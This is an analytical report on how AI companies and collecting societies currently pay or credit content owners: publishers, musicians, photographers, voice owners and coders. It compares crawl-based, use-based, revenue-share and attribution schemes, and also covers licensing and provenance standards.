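Several companies and collecting societies already pay for material used to produce AI output. They base payment on simple counts, such as crawler visits, appearances in search results or pictures in a training set. As far as their published terms show, none of them calculates a Shapley value or a least core. The company that pays often does the counting.

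### Flat fees for large owners

The largest published amounts are flat fees. *The Wall Street Journal*, which belongs to News Corp, reported in 2024 that News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. In 2025 it reported that Amazon was paying *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors half of a $5,000 fee per title for a three-year licence to train AI on their books. Authors could refuse, and the fee did not depend on what the model learned from the book.

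Few content owners are large enough to negotiate a flat fee. John Boyden told a webinar that compensation is "effectively zero" for the vast majority of publishers, according to *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026). Boyden was recruiting members for a licensing collective, but other accounts are similar. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) cites a publishing executive who said that talks with AI companies had almost stopped.

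The market has not closed completely. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that in November Condé Nast became the latest large publisher to sign a multi-year deal with Meta. But The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 deals, sees training becoming less common in the contracts. The newest schemes pay for pages that a model reads while answering.

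### Google's payments for a "significant" contribution

*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes the AI contribution pilot, which Google is testing after avoiding large lump-sum deals. Google pays when it judges that a publisher's content "significantly" contributed to an answer in its Gemini chatbot or its AI search features. It has approached at least dozens of publishers, and small and mid-sized ones have shown the most interest.

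Publishers in the pilot see a monthly payment figure but no explanation of how Google calculated it. If the payment falls, they can't tell whether their pages were less useful that month or Google changed its method. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the programme looked more like a "legal fig leaf" than a meaningful payout.

The word "significantly" could also affect how much Google pays. Suppose Google paid only for pages that supplied at least 30% of an answer (an invented threshold). A page that supplied half would earn something, but if four pages supplied a quarter each, Google would pay nobody. The total payment would then depend partly on how many pages Google chose to show the model.

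Publishers can leave the pilot at any time, but withholding their pages from Google is harder. Google's crawler collects pages for both search and AI training, as The Next Web (2026) points out, so a site that blocks it risks disappearing from search results. For a site that depends on Google for readers, the realistic alternative to the pilot may be to supply the same pages for free, in which case almost any payment would make joining worthwhile.

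### Cloudflare's move from crawls to uses

Cloudflare can stop crawlers before they reach the sites on its network, which include more than 20% of the web. Its *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes a scheme in which a site owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers must pay it. The crawler's operator accepts the price in its request, and Stripe processes the payment. TollBit, which offered a similar service earlier, says that more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its technology.

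A large advantage of paying by the crawl is that both the site and Cloudflare can see each crawl happen. An AI company can evade the charge only by disguising its crawler. Some operators try this. Pachal reports that someone used a trial account at the *Financial Times* to try to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses.

The disadvantage is that a crawl is a poor measure of a page's value. Conroy notes in Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* that a crawler might fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and use it in none. More than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit.

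Cloudflare therefore began replacing the scheme in July 2026, and its *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a beta version on 30 September. AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles billing and payouts. This ties payment more closely to value but removes the independent count. A company that leaves out a tenth of its uses cuts its bill by a tenth. A publisher could test for underreporting by asking the company's AI service questions that only the publisher's page answers, then checking whether the next report includes those uses.

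Companies also disagree about what counts as a use. Ceramic.ai, one of Cloudflare's first partners, pays when a page appears in its search results. Another, You.com, lets AI agents buy a particular premium item when they need it. Pachal describes pay per use more narrowly, as payment only when the content contributes to an answer. The company AirOps studied more than 548,000 pages and found that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves reaches its final answers. To pay publishers the same total, a price per page used in an answer would therefore have to be nearly seven times a price per retrieved page.

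The choice also changes who gets the money. The table divides $100 among three invented pages.

| Page | Crawls | Appearances in results | Uses in answers | Paid by crawl | Paid by appearance | Paid by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News page updated every hour | 600 | 300 | 10 | $60 | $30 | $10 |
| Builder's guide to damp walls | 10 | 400 | 80 | $1 | $40 | $80 |
| Forum thread | 390 | 300 | 10 | $39 | $30 | $10 |

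The answer column may underpay the forum, although it looks the fairest. Pachal cites a study by the company Ahrefs, which analyzed 1.4 million prompts and found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit for background on a topic but rarely credits it. A platform that counts only visible uses would pay nothing for the uncredited ones.

Ceramic's reports show publishers the queries that led to their pages, the passage that appeared and its average position in the results. Honest publishers can use the reports to check their payments and find gaps worth filling. The reports would also help a publisher who wanted to post pages that restate answers the service already gives.

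None of this reaches the data brokers, such as Exa and Parallel, which crawl the web and sell access to what they collect. Exa charges $1 for every 1,000 pages of full text. If it sold the builder's guide 10,000 times, it would collect $10, while the builder would get at most the fee for Exa's own crawls. Jonathan Roberts of the publisher People Inc. told Pachal that such companies "do not create things, they resell things." *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) reports that Cloudflare also has a separate gateway in closed beta that charges AI agents for each request. The gateway could charge an agent that visits the site directly, but not one that buys the text from a broker.

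### Yahoo and the Internet Licensing Collective

In November 2026, the collective that Boyden was promoting took the name Internet Licensing Collective and announced its first customer, Yahoo's AI search tool Scout. The collective is a nonprofit with more than 3,000 members, according to the launch statement quoted in Schwartz (2026), *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*.

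Yahoo pays the collective a blanket, revenue-based fee for all its members' content. In *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026), the collective's co-founder Doug Leeds would not say how much Yahoo pays. Leeds argues that linking the fee to revenue lets small companies start cheaply and makes successful ones pay more.

The collective then divides the fee according to how much content Scout used, whether it retrieved or displayed the content, and whether it credited the publisher. Deck (2026), in a Nieman Lab item on the same deal, quotes an example in which using an article to check a fact might earn less than displaying detailed election results and crediting the Associated Press. If displayed and credited content had a weight of 3 and a fact check had a weight of 1 (both invented for illustration), an answer that used both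 would earn the Associated Press 75% of the money and the newspaper that confirmed the figures 25%.

Counting displayed content is reasonable, but display is not the same as contribution. An undisplayed check that stops the tool from publishing the wrong winner may be worth more than the table of results. The extra payment for being credited is harder to defend, since AI search engines often cite sources that do not fully support what they say. Any such errors now misdirect payments as well as mislead readers.

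Under the blanket fee, Yahoo's bill does not rise with each use, so it gains little by underreporting use. It could gain by attributing less of its income to Scout. It might also have an interest in how the money is split, because Boyden listed Yahoo among the publishers the collective represents. If a fifth of the weighted use came from Yahoo's own sites, and those sites took part on the same terms, a fifth of the publishers' money would go back to Yahoo. An auditor would need to see both Scout's revenue and its record of which pages it used.

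Leeds calls the rules "transparent" and "incentive-aligned", but the launch statement doesn't specify whose incentives he means. The rules make joining very attractive to publishers because membership is free, members can leave after a month, and they may sign their own deals. The collective keeps a percentage of the licensing revenue to cover its costs. For comparison, News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) gives the example of a licensing agent that charges 10%.

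However, members' freedom to leave weakens the collective's bargaining position, because it cannot threaten to withhold everything if an AI company can sign its five most valuable members separately. An exclusive collective would have more power, but large publishers would be less willing to join, and competition authorities would be more likely to object.

The amount such licences might raise is uncertain. Guaglione reports an estimate by Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, that collective licensing could pay publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. That estimate comes from an economic model, and Yahoo's undisclosed fee is the only payment the collective has announced.

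### ProRata's Gist

ProRata, a start-up founded by the search-advertising pioneer Bill Gross, came closer to a complete division rule. It announced in 2024 that its AI search service, later named Gist, would give half of its revenue to the owners of the content it used. ProRata's software scores how much each source contributed to an answer and splits that half in proportion to the scores. If an answer earned two cents, one cent would go to the sources, and a newspaper with 30% of the total score would get 0.3 cents.

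ProRata gives each class a fixed share and measures individual contributions only among the sources. Publishers therefore know in advance what share of the revenue they will divide, unlike in Google's pilot. They still have to trust ProRata's scores and its revenue figures. The main limit is the size of the service, because half of a small search engine's income may pay a publisher less than a very small share of Google's.

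### Music

Record companies have moved from suing AI music services to licensing them. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio and Suno the next month. The companies announced licensed services that artists could choose to join, but gave no payment amounts and no formula for dividing the fees among recordings. An artist could therefore join without being able to compare the likely payment with the value of the music.

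The collecting society STIM has published more of its method. Its licence, introduced in September 2025, combines licensing fees with a share of revenue and requires AI companies to use outside software that traces generated songs to the works behind them. Sureel was the first supplier. Using an outside supplier is better than letting the payer score its own output, but it doesn't make the scores accurate. Zhang and colleagues found four attribution methods too weak to base royalties on, but they did not test Sureel's software. Until somebody tests it against retrained models, STIM's equal payment for training on each work is the safer part of the scheme.

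In 2024, the German society GEMA asked AI companies for 30% of their net income from generating music. GEMA would still have to choose a rule for dividing the money among its members.

Streaming services must decide how much to pay people who upload AI-made songs. Deezer doesn't recommend tracks that it identifies as fully AI-made, which reduces their plays without changing the royalty for each play. Since 2024 Spotify has paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous year, whether or not AI made them. Under that rule, someone who spread 2.5 million fake plays over 5,000 generated songs, 500 each, would earn nothing, but neither would an honest beginner whose first song had 900 plays.

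### Pictures, voices and actors

Stock-photo companies were among the first to pay for training, and none of the three largest schemes relied on attribution scores. Shutterstock set up a contributor fund in 2022 that shares what AI companies pay for datasets, in proportion to how much of each contributor's material the datasets contain. Adobe paid contributors a first bonus in 2023 for the training of its image model, Firefly. It based the amount on how many pictures each person had supplied and how often customers had licensed them over a 12-month period. Getty Images said in 2023 that it would pay partly for each file and partly according to past licensing income.

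Whether a scheme pays per file or per licence has a large effect on each contributor's share. Suppose one photographer has 10,000 pictures that customers licensed 100 times in total, and another has 500 pictures that they licensed 900 times. Payment per file gives the first photographer 95% of the money, payment per licence gives 10%, and an even mixture of the two gives 53%.

Payment per file also encourages contributors to upload near-duplicates, such as ten almost identical sunsets. Sales are harder to fake, because somebody has to pay for each licence, and they reward work that people wanted. But they are a doubtful measure of how much a picture contributed to a model's training, since a rarely sold photograph of an unusual tool may have been the only one of its kind in the training set.

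Payments are much easier to assign for voices, because the user picks a voice by name and the company does not have to estimate which one it used. The speech company ElevenLabs lets people add a clone of their own voice to a library and pays them according to how much text other users turn into speech with it, though the voice owner still depends on the company's count of that text. The same method would work for a celebrity's likeness or a cartoon character in a generated video if the user selects it from a licensed list, but not if the prompt describes the character without naming it.

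The contract that the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached with the studios in 2023 sets a different rule for film actors. When a studio uses a digital replica made during an actor's employment on a film, it pays the actor for the days they would have had to work. The union can check the number of days against ordinary production schedules, which is far easier than estimating how much the replica added to ticket sales.

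### Code

No major coding assistant is known to pay open-source authors for the code it generates. The nearest arrangement is a 2024 deal that pays Stack Overflow for giving OpenAI access to its questions and answers, but the programmers who wrote the answers did not get a share.

Most open-source authors never set a price. Common licences let anyone use the code if they keep the author's copyright notice, so a coding assistant's most obvious failure is not giving credit. GitHub's Copilot can tell a user when a suggestion matches public code and link to the original project and its licence. This catches only copied passages, so if the model learned a good way to handle errors from an author's library, that author gets neither money nor a link.

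### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Basis of payment | What triggers or sets it | Who counts | What a contributor can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large publishers' deals | Flat fee | Signing a contract | No count needed | The contract |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, TollBit | Crawl | A crawler fetches a page | The toll company | The site's own server records |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Use | Use | An appearance or purchase that the buyer reports | The AI company | Usage reports and test questions |
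| Google's pilot | Measured contribution | Google judges a contribution significant | Google | A monthly total |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Share of revenue, split by use | Yahoo's revenue, then use in Scout | Depends on Yahoo's records | The allocation rules |
| ProRata's Gist | Fixed half of revenue, split by measured contribution | Use in an answer | ProRata | The fixed percentage |
| STIM's licence | Fees and a share of revenue, split partly by measured contribution | Training and generated songs | Outside attribution software | Depends on access to the software's results |
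| Shutterstock's fund | Share of dataset sales, split by volume | Sale of a dataset | Shutterstock | The contributor's own files |
| Adobe's Firefly bonus | Pictures supplied and past licences | Adobe's decision to pay | Adobe | The contributor's own sales |
| ElevenLabs' voice library | Use | Another user generates speech | ElevenLabs | The company's usage figures |

The schemes do best on voluntary participation, since most let an owner refuse or leave, although refusing may not remove a work from a model already trained on it. Any scheme that divides a stated percentage can easily achieve budget balance, but nobody can check this for Google, which has not said what sum it is dividing. No operator has published a test of its defences against copies or false names. These defences matter most in schemes that count files or appearances.

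Whether groups of contributors would leave gets little attention, probably because publishers who left together would have no model of their own. The schemes differ most in how they reward effort, because better work can increase payments for sales or recorded uses but not flat fees.

### Who gets nothing

The schemes in the table pay for information that a model gets from web pages, but none pays a person for writing a prompt, even if it contains the same information. The woman with the damp cottage supplied facts about her north wall that no web page contained, and an article based on them would earn her nothing from Google, Yahoo or ProRata. She could have been paid if she had put the same account on her own website, joined the collective and waited for Scout to read it.

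Prompt authors earn money when they publish the result themselves. YouTube gives a channel owner 55% of the advertising revenue from ordinary videos. If an eligible AI-made video earns $1,000, the uploader gets $550, however long the prompt took to write, and the people whose videos trained the model get none of it. The AI company collects its subscription fee in advance. Prompt authors can lose this option for songs. When Udio made its deal with Universal, it stopped users from downloading their songs, so they could no longer sell them elsewhere.

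People also sell prompts to each other on marketplaces. The buyer pays for the prompt as a product, and the seller gets no share of what the buyer earns with it.

Training-data owners without a large catalogue or a collecting society are the next largest group left out. The builder could join the Internet Licensing Collective and receive a fee when Scout uses his page, but under that licence the developers of the other models that learned from the page years ago would owe him nothing.

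### Credit without money

Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used set of open licences, argues that AI companies could credit their sources much more than they do. Jack Hardinges of Creative Commons and Irina Bejan of the nonprofit OpenMined make the case in *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026). They cite a study in which more than 30% of responses from leading AI models with web search named no source. They argue that this is avoidable, because a model that retrieves pages before answering can link each claim to a page.

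Anthropic's Claude can divide retrieved material into numbered chunks and cite the ones that support a claim, and its Citations feature copies the passage word for word into the answer. Pleias, a developer of small open models, trains its models to write the answer and the supporting quotation together. Pleias's method is more flexible, but it cannot guarantee that the quotation matches the original exactly.

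These links work better for crediting contributors than for paying them. They often omit a work's title, author, source or licence, all of which Creative Commons recommends including.

Credit in an AI summary brings a source few readers. Conroy cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study, which found that when Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link inside it 1% of the time and an ordinary search result 8% of the time. At that rate, a builder named in 100,000 summaries would get at most about 1,000 visitors, and fewer if the summaries also linked to other sites. Being named might still win him local customers.

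Owners can also ask for credit in advance. Websites have long used a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. The collective's standard, Really Simple Licensing, adds licensing terms to that file. According to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*, a site can choose free use, attribution, a subscription, or payment per crawl or per answer. RSL Collective (2025) announced a version, developed with Creative Commons, that also lets creators require a contribution in money or in kind. This suits a volunteer encyclopedia that wants to keep its text free but would like help with server costs.

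The terms can also differ by user and purpose. A charity could allow web search and educational use of its guide but require payment for AI summaries. With robots.txt, by contrast, many publishers must choose between allowing everything and losing their place in search, according to RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee in January 2026.

Digiday observed that licensing standards of this kind have no real enforcement and work only if AI companies respect them. Boyden says Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver pages for a large part of the web, have agreed to use the standard to check crawlers. If they also block crawlers that refuse the terms, a site's licensing notice has some force against crawlers they can identify, but none against copies of the page on other sites.

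### Records of rights and origin

Paying or crediting the right person also requires knowing who made a work. Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025), in *Content ARCs*, propose linking three kinds of record for this purpose:

1. *Authenticity*: a record of where a file came from and how people have edited it.
2. *Rights*: a licence that software can read, issued by an owner whose identity others can verify.
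3. *Compensation*: a payment that follows automatically when somebody uses the licence.

The first step is the most advanced. An industry standard called C2PA attaches a signed record to a file, listing the tools that made it and any source files it includes. If an illustrator combined two licensed photographs with an AI-generated background, the record could name all three. The signature lets anyone detect later changes, but not entries that were false when signed.

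Many social platforms strip this information from files that users upload. Balan and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a copy in a registry and finding it through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the picture itself. They criticise the fingerprint method in one international standard because its codes have only 64 bits, which gives an even chance that two of five billion pictures share a code by accident. Such matches would still be rare, since by the same formula a trillion pictures would produce only about 27,000 accidental pairs. Their other objection is more serious for payments. The method misses small differences between images, so it could credit one photographer with another's very similar picture.

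Balan and colleagues would like to pay for each training work's influence on a generated image, but they accept that causal methods of measuring that influence do not yet scale to billions of works. The payments they could automate now depend on recorded events, such as a fee each time somebody downloads a licensed dataset.

Balan and colleagues found no standard for machine-readable rights and payments comparable to C2PA. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) has since covered part of that gap. In its evidence to Parliament, the RSL Collective compared its standard with 11 others and gave it the only "yes" for automated licensing and for audit trails. The Collective has an interest in the result and judged some rivals strictly. It credited C2PA's training permissions for images only, while Balan and colleagues say that C2PA's records also work for video, audio and text.

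The collective concedes that its standard cannot establish whether a work is genuine. A site could copy the builder's article, attach a licence notice with a price, and collect the fee when an AI company uses the copy. To prevent that, the collective would need a dated record of the original as well as the notice.
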